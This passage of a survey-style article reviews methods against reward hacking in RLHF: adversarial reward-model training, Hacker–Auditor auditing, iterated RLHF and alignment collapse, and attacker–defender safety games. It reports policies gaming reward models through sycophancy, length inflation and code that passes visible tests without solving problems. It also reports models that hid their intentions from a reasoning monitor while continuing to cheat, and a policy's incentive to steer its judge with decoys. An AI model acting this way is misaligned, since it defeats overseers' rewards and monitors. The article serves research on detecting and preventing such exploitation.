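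In their experiments, Ji and colleagues set λ to 1 and passed the first term of the loss through a logistic function to keep it from dominating. They trained a Mistral-7B model for three rounds on about 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 60.1 to 64.5. DPO reached 62.0, and SPIN peaked at 62.7 after one round, then fell to 60.6. The model improved steadily while SPIN declined, which suggests that anchoring the critic to comparisons helps. However, these tests have fixed answers, and the researchers used only one random seed and did not measure exploitation.

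### Drawing the boundary of the set

SPAC penalizes the critic for fitting the data poorly. Other methods fix the set of allowed rewards in advance, and the choice of set determines which errors they can guard against.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) considers every reward function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a set margin of the best one. The policy then maximises its worst-case lead over its previous version across these functions. Importantly, the method also collects new labels in each round. An "enhancer" policy looks for responses about which the comparisons so far give the least information, and a labeller compares them with responses from the previous policy. In the opening example, a few comparisons involving the suspect response would rule out one of the two functions. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known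 features, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as d²/ε².

GPT-4 supplied the labels in Jia's experiments. After 300 rounds, a Qwen2-7B model averaged 72.4 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 67.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning that also collected new labels. Removing the worst-case step hurt performance more than removing the enhancer, which is some evidence that the game itself helps. The tests again had fixed answers, so they don't measure whether the policy learned to cater to GPT-4's preferences.

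Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow every reward that has a given correlation c with the proxy reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They solve the adversary's problem exactly. If q is the proxy, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case improvement over that policy is

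c · E[q] − √(1 − c²) · √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) − E[q]² )

where E[q] is the policy's average proxy score. The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of distance from the reference policy, and it grows very quickly when the policy favours rare responses. For a policy that always gives one response of reference probability p, it equals 1/p − 1.

If the correlation is 0.9, a response that makes up 1% of the reference policy's output and scores 3 standard deviations above the mean has a worst-case improvement of −1.4. A response that makes up 10% and scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean has a worst-case improvement of +0.2, so the pessimistic choice is the more common response, despite its lower score.

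The formula also shows that this kind of pessimism is close to an ordinary penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The adversary has no information about which rare responses are bad, so it lowers the reward for all of them, including excellent ones. The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the policy never writes something the reference policy could not. If the policy does write such a response, nothing constrains the adversary, which can make the reward arbitrarily low. Across five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises drift.

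The adversary of Ono and colleagues has much less freedom. It can only make small changes to the last layer of the reward model, which turns an internal representation of the response into a score. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how large a change to the last layer would reverse that decision:

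radius = |score − group average| / distance of the response's representation from the group's average representation

It then multiplies the response's effect on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of change the adversary may make. Suppose a response scores 0.5 above average, its representation lies at a distance of 2, and ε is 0.1. The radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the response keeps 60% of its effect. At a distance of 10, the radius is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the response less likely even though it scored above average. An unusual response must therefore score well above average for training to make it more likely.

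Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO in the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues. In most settings, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate under the gold model, ahead of an ensemble and of AdvPO, an earlier method that optimises against a pessimistic reward within a confidence region. It needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data. But it does not correct errors that small changes to the last layer cannot reverse, such as a strong and consistent bias toward flattery.

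Apart from the new labels that Jia collects, these pessimistic methods add no information about true preference. They change how the policy uses the comparisons and can keep it from favoring responses whose high estimated reward the comparisons don't support.

### Updating the reward model against the policy

In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model takes an active part. The objective is

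min over r, max over π of { average r on π's responses − average r on "golden" responses }

subject to two limits. The policy must stay close to the reference policy, and the reward model must keep agreeing with the human comparisons. The second limit separates this method, APO, from the discriminators trained only on example answers.

In each round, the policy answers a set of prompts that already have golden answers. The researchers train a new reward model on the original comparisons plus pairs in which the golden answer is preferred and the policy's answer is rejected. They then freeze the reward model and train the policy on its scores with a standard method such as DPO. The next round begins with the new policy's answers.

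The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 writing the golden answers to about 20,000 prompts. The reward model's agreement with human choices on test pairs rose from 63.0% to 66.7% in the first round, then to 67.1% and 67.6% in the next two. Most of the gain came before the two players had much chance to respond to each other, so GPT-4's answers probably contributed more to it than the game did. Further training without the golden pairs reached only 63.5%. When the researchers instead dropped the human comparisons, agreement fell to 56.6%, too low for the reward model to be useful in training a policy.

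That failure fits a warning in the survey by Wang and colleagues that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into exploitation that is harder to detect, unless something outside the game, such as human preferences, anchors the evaluator. APO's anchor was not always enough. When the researchers kept updating one reward model instead of training a new one each round, the policy did best of all in the second round, but training failed in the third. By then, the reward model's calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, had reached 0.093, compared with 0.031 for a freshly trained one.

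The policies also improved. After one round of DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose from 68.9% to 74.2% with the APO reward model. GPT-4 wrote the golden answers and was also a judge, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for its own style, although a small human evaluation on 100 prompts also favoured APO. The study did not track the judge's score and true quality over a long training run, so it cannot show whether APO delays over-optimisation.

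### Searching for responses that split the judges

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for the reward model's errors directly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning against two reward models, R₁ (the target) and R₂. For a response that R₁ scores above the starting model's average, the adversary receives

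R₁ − λ · R₂

and for any other response it receives a heavy penalty. It therefore looks for text that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes. The researchers set λ to about 10.

A filter kept only responses on which the two models disagreed far more than usual. The researchers paired each one with an ordinary, above-average response, marking the ordinary response as preferred and the filtered one as rejected. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

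Nobody labels the new pairs, so the method relies on disagreement to indicate poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Disagreement is thus mostly noise unless it is extreme, which also counts against ensemble methods that subtract a penalty for disagreement on every response.

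The attacks worked on some of the best reward models of the time. Each model scored the adversary's response higher than the other response in the pair, but people judged it worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The adversary's responses were visibly defective, in different ways for different models. Over-training an ordinary policy against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time.

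Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary RLHF. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the standard pipeline. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar.

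The search misses responses that both reward models overrate, because the adversary's reward steers it away from them. Bukharin and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. In the opening example, with λ = 10, a suspect response that scores 3 and −1 earns the adversary 13 points. If the second reward model gave that response 2, the adversary would earn −17, less than the −9 for the honest response.

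### Training on deliberately damaged text

Adversarial examples don't have to come from a trained opponent. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, alter the responses in the reward model's training data and penalise any increase in score:

penalty = max(0, score of altered response − score of original)²

The alterations include small spelling and word-order errors, token swaps chosen to raise the score, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. The researchers also train the model on slightly perturbed internal representations of the words. Random damage does not improve an answer, and the penalty adds this fact about true preference, which is missing from the comparisons. The penalty requires no human labels, but it covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include.

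Protection against one type of alteration often gave little protection against another. Combining the methods worked best. With up to 512 steps of search, this reduced the success rate of attacks using simple edits from 93% to 63% on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed more edits. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made the models fully robust.

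They then used the hardened reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies on 1,774 prompts. At the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with a hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary one and lost 42.6%. At the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the reference policy.

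A better result with less drift is encouraging, because weaker optimisation alone would normally reduce quality. But the ordinary policy was probably not over-optimised. It beat the starting model by more under the weaker penalty than under the stronger one, so extra drift was still helping. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a modestly better reward than of protection against a decline in quality.

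*RubricArmor* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics, the lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. It repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

### A hacker and an auditor

Adv-RM needs a second reward model that can detect the first one's mistakes. Adversarial Reward Auditing (Beigi and colleagues) replaces this second model with a classifier, the Auditor, that learns to recognize exploitation inside a single reward model, which stays frozen throughout.

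The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of a response, just before the model reduces it to a score, and estimates the probability A that the response is genuine. Its positive examples are the preferred responses from the human comparisons, provided they also pass a ground-truth check for the task. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, a language model that trains to maximise

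R + λ · log A − β · KL(Hacker ‖ starting model)

R is the frozen reward model's score. The middle term penalizes the Hacker when its response is detected. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is only 0.05 points when A = 0.9 but 2.3 points when A = 0.01. The KL term keeps the Hacker's responses within the range of plausible text.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, and calling them exploits would mislead the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues therefore rank them by a suspicion score:

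suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

Excess reward is how far the Hacker's response outscores the human-preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Alignment measures whether, in the reward model's internal representation, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. If the rejected response scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the Hacker's 3, the excess is 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if the alignment is 0.9, and 1.6 if it is 0.2.

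To keep the two players balanced, the Auditor follows almost the same update schedule as GAPT's discriminator. After the first 200 steps, it updates only while its average confidence in the Hacker's latest responses is above 0.5. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor so that it doesn't react to every small change in the Auditor.

A replay buffer holds up to 1,000 past responses that were highly suspicious but still fooled the Auditor. Part of each training batch comes from this buffer, and a response leaves once the Auditor detects it easily. Replaying these responses guards against the forgetting that Ma and colleagues found in discriminators. When the researchers cut the buffer to 250 responses, the final policy's rate of code gaming rose from 18.4% to 25.0%.

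In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy on a gated reward:

gated reward = R × A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With these values and γ = 2, an exploit with a raw score of 3 keeps a reward of 0.13, while an honest response with a raw score of 1 keeps 0.79. The reward model alone could hardly tell the two groups apart, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. (The formula needs positive scores. Multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it and reward the suspicious response.)

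### What auditing achieved

The experiments covered excessive length, sycophancy and code gaming. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means satisfying the visible tests without solving the problem. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. For Llama-3.1-8B the results included:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programs passing held-out tests |
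|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by nine points. Auditing brought sycophancy almost back to its level before RLHF and kept nearly all the helpfulness. Code gaming fell by two-thirds but remained almost five times as common as before RLHF. In the length experiment, PPO more than doubled the length of answers, while auditing kept them to an average of 157 tokens, about a tenth longer than before RLHF. The pattern was the same for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

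Even without the Auditor, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced both kinds of exploitation more than Adv-RM did. A Hacker that searches for responses that one reward model overrates can apparently find errors that two similar reward models share. Adding the Auditor lowered sycophancy by a further 6.7 points and code gaming by a further 13.9.

In other ablations, most of the Auditor's benefit came from training on the Hacker's responses at all, and the geometry added a little. Sycophancy was 49.2% when the Auditor's negative examples were random, 40.3% when they were all of the Hacker's responses, 38.1% with only the excess-reward half of the suspicion score, and 36.4% with the full score. To check whether the Auditor had merely learned to measure alignment, the researchers built a test set in which exploits were well aligned and genuine responses were not. The chance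 that the Auditor ranked a genuine response above an exploit fell only from 82% to 79%. Giving the Hacker a stronger incentive to evade detection reduced sycophancy further, to 34.9%, but helpfulness fell to 73.9.

Exploitation spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training one only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. The defence transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. But the Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training on all three tasks lowered it to 21.4%. An Auditor therefore offers limited protection against a kind of exploitation that its Hacker was not trained on.

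### How far the results reach

The main reason for caution is that the Auditor's positive examples were checked against ground truth. These checks gave the Auditor information about true preference that the reward model and most of the rival methods in the table lacked. Such checks exist for programs and questions with known answers, but not for advice, essays and most conversation, where the Auditor would have to rely on the same human choices that caused the reward model's errors.

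The frozen Auditor is another weakness. Once it stops learning, the gated reward is a fixed function of the response, and a policy can search it for errors. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around, and the same applies to a frozen Auditor, even though it checks every response during training. They expect the Auditor to hold because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and the policy is under milder pressure than the Hacker was. That is plausible for runs of ordinary length. The discriminator that Ye and colleagues froze lasted about 300 steps, though it had not gone through a similar adversarial stage. A harder test would train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor and record how long the gate held.

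All the policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may find exploits that a Hacker of this size would not. Code gaming, the hardest of the three to suppress, also needed the largest Auditor. The method requires access to the reward model's internal representations, so it can't be used with reward models available only through an outside provider.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can miss failures that follow the direction of the human preferences or come from faults in the comparisons. The flattering response H is one such failure. If labellers chose H 60% of the time, many of the preferred responses are flattering, and the direction from rejected to preferred points towards flattery. The Hacker's flattering responses then look well aligned and get a low suspicion score. The responses labellers preferred are also used as genuine examples in the Auditor's training,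 unless a ground-truth check removes them.

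## What happens when the policy and the reward model are retrained in turn?

Iterated RLHF collects new human comparisons after each round of training, rather than relying on a frozen reward model or Auditor. People compare the policy's latest responses, and developers refit the reward model on those comparisons before training the policy again.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response unlike any that people have compared. In searching for high scores, the policy learns to write it, which exposes the error to labellers. They reject the response, and the reward model gives it a low score after being refitted on their judgments.

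This kind of repair works only if the new labels reflect true preference. If labellers kept choosing the flattering response H 60% of the time, no number of rounds would remove it. The reward model must also have enough capacity to learn the correction without making its other scores less accurate.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues to several rounds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the labellers, the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model picked the better one, and a new proxy learned from the results. The policy then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.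 The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every setup, and varied three design choices:

| Design choice | Options | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only, a sample from every round, or all rounds together | All rounds together |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model, mean or minimum of all reward models so far, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference between the newest, mean and averaged models |
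| Starting point for the policy | Last policy, a blend of its weights before and after the last round, or the original reference policy | Original reference policy |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, provided the policy restarted from the reference each time, the score stayed positive at that divergence regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every setup.

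Part of the improvement came from having more labels. When the researchers kept all the comparisons, the fourth reward model was trained on four times as many as the first, and larger datasets are known to reduce over-optimisation. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first, which was trained on the same number. This is good evidence that labels on the policy's recent responses are especially useful. A stricter test would also have trained a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses.

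Better reward models did not repair a policy that was already damaged. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which limits how much further training can improve it. Blending old and new weights helped on average, but not in the runs with the worst over-optimisation. Restarting from the reference policy was safer, although it discards the previous round's progress. With proxies of 160 million parameters, every approach did better, and taking the mean or minimum score from several reward models worked nearly as well as keeping all the data.

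The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and refitting it on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Strong optimisation violates that condition. In the example with H, at β = 0.01, raising H's lead in score from 0.04 to 0.06 increases its share of responses from 36% to 80%.

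### A repaired reward model with new weaknesses

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried a single repair on a much larger model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

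The researchers listed 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new comparisons from responses written during training. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the habits and the rejected response showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new policy's exploits were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so this standard measure did not show how exploitable either version was.

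This repair was weaker than the one iterated RLHF is meant to provide, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. Language models had identified the habits, and the preferred response also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. Any error not among those habits could therefore carry over into the new labels.

### A leader and a follower

Standard iterated RLHF trains each policy as if the reward model would never change. An alternative treats the process as a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. The leader commits to a strategy, the follower observes it and chooses the best reply, and the leader can plan for that reply. Here the policy leads, and the reward model follows by refitting to the policy's labelled responses.

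Cai and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, STA-RLHF, and place SPAC in the same family, although SPAC's critic responds to the policy by lowering its score rather than by learning from new labels. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* describes a game between two policies, in which the second receives the first one's response and tries to improve on it.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate what a leader that planned ahead would optimise. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the parameters the reward model reaches after refitting on the policy's responses. The full gradient is then

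dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which holds the reward model fixed. The rest of the full gradient, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy would shift the refitted reward model and how that shift would affect the policy's score.

Following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training on an effective reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y), where I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y)

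The influence function I, a tool from statistics, estimates how the reward model's parameters would move if one labelled response counted slightly more in the training data. ∇ℓ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on that response, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average score of the policy's responses. The added term is therefore positive if learning from this response would raise that average score, and negative if it would lower it.

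### Alignment collapse in a linear example

A policy trained without the steering term can exploit the reward model's blind spots, and refitting the reward model on the resulting responses sustains the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

Their simplest example represents a response as a list of 50 numbers. True quality U peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the other 47, which are noise, are 0. It falls quickly as any number moves away from these values. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 numbers, so it can learn that a higher number is better but not that the number can be too high. Instead of a KL penalty, the policy's objective subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared numbers.

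Assume at first that the weights already point in the right direction, so only the distance d along it matters. The best distance is √12, or about 3.46, and with the settings of the simulation

U = 10 · exp(−0.3 · (d − 3.46)²)

The reward model scores the response as w · d. The policy maximises w · d − 0.1d² by setting d = 5w. Refitting then adjusts w until the score matches the true quality. Neither step changes the values further when w is about 1 and d is about 5. True quality there is only about 5, half the maximum possible, even though every label was accurate.

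The reward model also scores the policy's final response correctly, so a developer who compared its scores with new labels for that response would see no gap. The error appears only in nearby responses. The model underrates the response at a distance of 4.5, scoring it 4.5 when its true quality is 7.2, and overrates the one at 5.5, scoring it 5.5 when its true quality is 2.9.

The steering term uses these errors. Training the reward model on the response at 5.5 would lower w, and with it the scores of all the policy's responses, so the effective reward of that response is below its score. Training on the response at 4.5 would raise w, so its effective reward is above its score. Both effects push the policy back towards the peak. If the policy's objective fully accounted for the refit, its score would match U, so the policy would maximise U − 0.1d² and stop at a distance of 3.35, where quality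 is 9.96.

Noise makes the collapse worse. In the original example, the noise numbers start with small random weights. Gauthier and colleagues prove that if the policy moves to its best response in every round, all its responses lie on the line set by the starting weights. The labels then contain information only about how far to move along that line, so the reward model never learns to ignore the noise. For a typical set of starting weights, the best quality on the line is about 6, and training settles at about 3.9. Their simulation, in which the policy takes one small step per round, showed a similar decline as the policy drifted into the noise.

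### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. Calculating the term exactly requires the inverse of H, which is impractical for a large reward model. The first-order version replaces H with the identity matrix and considers only how learning from a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model trains on squared error, the correction is

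−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the response's score reacts to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones.

In the linear example, FPO brought the policy close to the ideal response. This is expected because the correction includes the true quality U. For the ideal response, ‖∇r‖² is 12, and γ was 0.1, so the score plus the correction equals 1.2U − 0.2r, which means the policy was training mostly on true quality. A developer who could measure U for every response would not need a reward model.

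A "lookahead" version avoids this by replacing U with information from the last update:

r(x, y) under the new reward model − r(x, y) under the previous one

If refitting lowers a response's score, the previous reward model was probably overrating it. When the labels are comparisons rather than numbers, the method uses the change in the score gap between the response and a reference response, which requires no additional labels.

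### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. Standard iterated RLHF picked the answer with the highest score, while FPO picked the one with the highest sum of score and correction. The policy then trained to imitate the chosen answer, and the reward model learned from a comparison of that answer with a reference answer.

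The researchers then had Qwen3.5-9B compare the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were about 49% for all three policies, so FPO did not noticeably harm general ability.

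The larger gain came from the version that queried the simulated labeller about all eight answers, while the standard method queried it only about the chosen one. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from planning ahead rather than from the extra information. The lookahead version is a fairer comparison, but its lead is small. It won 52.5% of the time if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 would roughly double in a two-sided test.

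The simulated labeller is another problem, because it was a frozen copy of the starting model and preferred whichever answer it found more predictable, word by word. A correction based on its preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much like a KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained policies only with one another, so the results don't show whether any of them improved on the original model. The judge's instructions also penalised confident false statements, which favoured cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard policy correctly answered that none do, while FPO with true preferences declined to answer.

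### When does collapse happen?

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, so refitting has exactly one possible result. Neural networks do not generally have strongly convex losses. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training, and at each point the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. The first-order correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports the approximation, but the exact formula is harder to justify when refitting could produce several different results.

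Collapse also depends on the reward model's size and how many past responses remain in its training data. In the same small setting, standard training got stuck far from the best response when the reward model had two layers of 32 units. Widening the layers to 256 units largely solved the problem, as did keeping every past response. Keeping 500 past responses instead of 1 did not reliably help. In the Llama experiment, the reward model could adjust only its final layer and trained on one new comparison at a time, which made collapse more likely.

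These results fit well with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose reward models were also much smaller than the gold model. Over-optimisation still shrank from round to round when they kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy each time. The runs that continued from a damaged policy look most like alignment collapse. Keeping old data, restarting the policy and using a larger reward model are simpler than FPO, and the current evidence for them is stronger.

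### Could the policy learn to steer its judge?

A policy that accounts for its effect on the reward model has an incentive to influence that model. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the exact steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. Whether this matters depends on what the reward model learns from.

Fitting the reward model by least squares makes its average score equal the average true quality if labellers give accurate numerical scores, all the training data comes from the current policy, and the reward model can shift all its scores by the same amount. Under these conditions, the policy can raise its average score after refitting only by writing better responses, so its incentive to steer the reward model is harmless.

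If the labels are wrong, the incentive becomes harmful. A foresighted policy would write H more often because it accounts for the labellers' future approval. Comparisons cause a different problem. They do not force the average score to match average quality, so the policy could benefit from decoys. For example, it might occasionally write a terrible short answer. Labellers would reject it, and the retrained reward model would then score long answers higher, including the ones the policy usually writes. The exact formula can give such a decoy a bonus even if the reward model overrates the decoy, because the formula counts the effect on all the policy's responses.

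The first-order correction removes most of this incentive. It includes only a response's effect on its own score, and ‖∇r‖² is never negative, so an overrated response always loses reward and an underrated one always gains. In the version for comparisons, the corresponding factor can be negative for some pairs, so the correction's sign is less reliable.

Lookahead FPO estimates the sign of the reward model's error from the model's latest change. In the Llama run, this estimate matched the true sign for about 93% of candidate answers. But when labellers wrongly approve of a response and its score rises, the correction adds a further bonus, reinforcing a labelling error that ordinary training would only have followed.

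### Adapting together

A policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that hide exploitation. The survey by Wang and colleagues illustrates this with an experiment in which a monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning and continued to cheat. The survey also reports that systems that generate all their own reward signals often fail to develop a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

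Dynalize, the main method of Baldo and colleagues, adapts the reward during a single training run. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's responses along with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Each new habit goes on a list, and a smaller model checks every response against that list. Each match lowers the policy's reward by 0.5 points.

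The counselling policy finished with a MindEval score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 for training on the reward model alone. GLM 5.2 also served as the MindEval judge, but Kimi K3 ranked the two policies in the same order, at 4.06 and 3.54. On a creative-writing benchmark, the corresponding scores were 60.5 and 54.8. Without the penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Even with them, scores fell slightly from their peaks, from 3.92 to 3.80 on MindEval and from 62.1 to 60.5 on the creative-writing benchmark.

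A habit leaves the list when none of the sampled responses show it, so it could return later and go unpenalised until GLM 5.2 detects it again. More importantly, the list can only include behaviour that GLM 5.2 identifies as bad. Repetitive openings are easy to detect, but a confident falsehood that GLM 5.2 misclassifies as true would never be penalised. As the obvious exploits are penalised, training puts more pressure on the policy to find exploits that its evaluators can't detect.

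## What does the policy learn when its opponent writes the prompts?

In an attacker–defender game, the attacker writes prompts meant to make the defender fail, and a judge's verdict on the defender's responses determines both players' rewards. Most of this work concerns safety, where the defender fails by giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request.

The attacker can only look for failures that the judge recognises. Leaving refusals aside, each response in a zero-sum game falls into one of four cases:

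| | Judge calls the response safe | Judge calls the response harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The response is safe | The defender earns a deserved reward | False alarm: the attacker earns a reward, and the defender learns to avoid a good response |
| The response is harmful | Missed harm: the defender earns a reward, and the attacker tries other prompts | Weak spot: the attacker earns a reward, and the defender learns to respond safely |

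The game is good at finding weak spots in the policy. It also finds harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, because the attacker gets the same reward for them, and these false alarms make the defender too cautious. But the attacker loses whenever the judge misses a harmful response, so it learns to avoid the prompts that would expose those misses. New human labels could correct the judge, but the safety games below collect none during training.

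### Two models taking turns

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained two separate language models, a defender π and an attacker μ, on the objective

max over π, min over μ of E[r(x, y) − D(x)]

The attacker writes the prompt x and the defender writes the response y. The reward r is a toxicity classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is safe. D measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones in wording and meaning, so the attacker scores higher when its prompts vary. Without such a term, the attacker would converge on the single prompt that works best. Training alternates between 200 steps for the defender and 400 for the attacker. As in several of the preference games, the convergence proof applies to the average policies, not the last ones.

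On 2,000 harmful prompts collected by Anthropic, attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time against a model trained only by imitation and 10.9% after ordinary RLHF. The game lowered the rate to 9.3% without the diversity term and 4.5% with it, so the adaptive attacker helped little until it was rewarded for varying its prompts. Training against a defender that kept improving also made the attacker more effective. Its prompts succeeded 48.6% of the time against three other models, compared with 33.6% for an attacker trained with a diversity reward against a fixed model.

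Zheng and colleagues also used a toxicity classifier to measure safety in these tests, so harmful responses that such classifiers tend to miss could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one model as both attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. Training works as follows:

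1. The researchers take 26,000 simple requests from a dataset called WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half benign. Half of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest.
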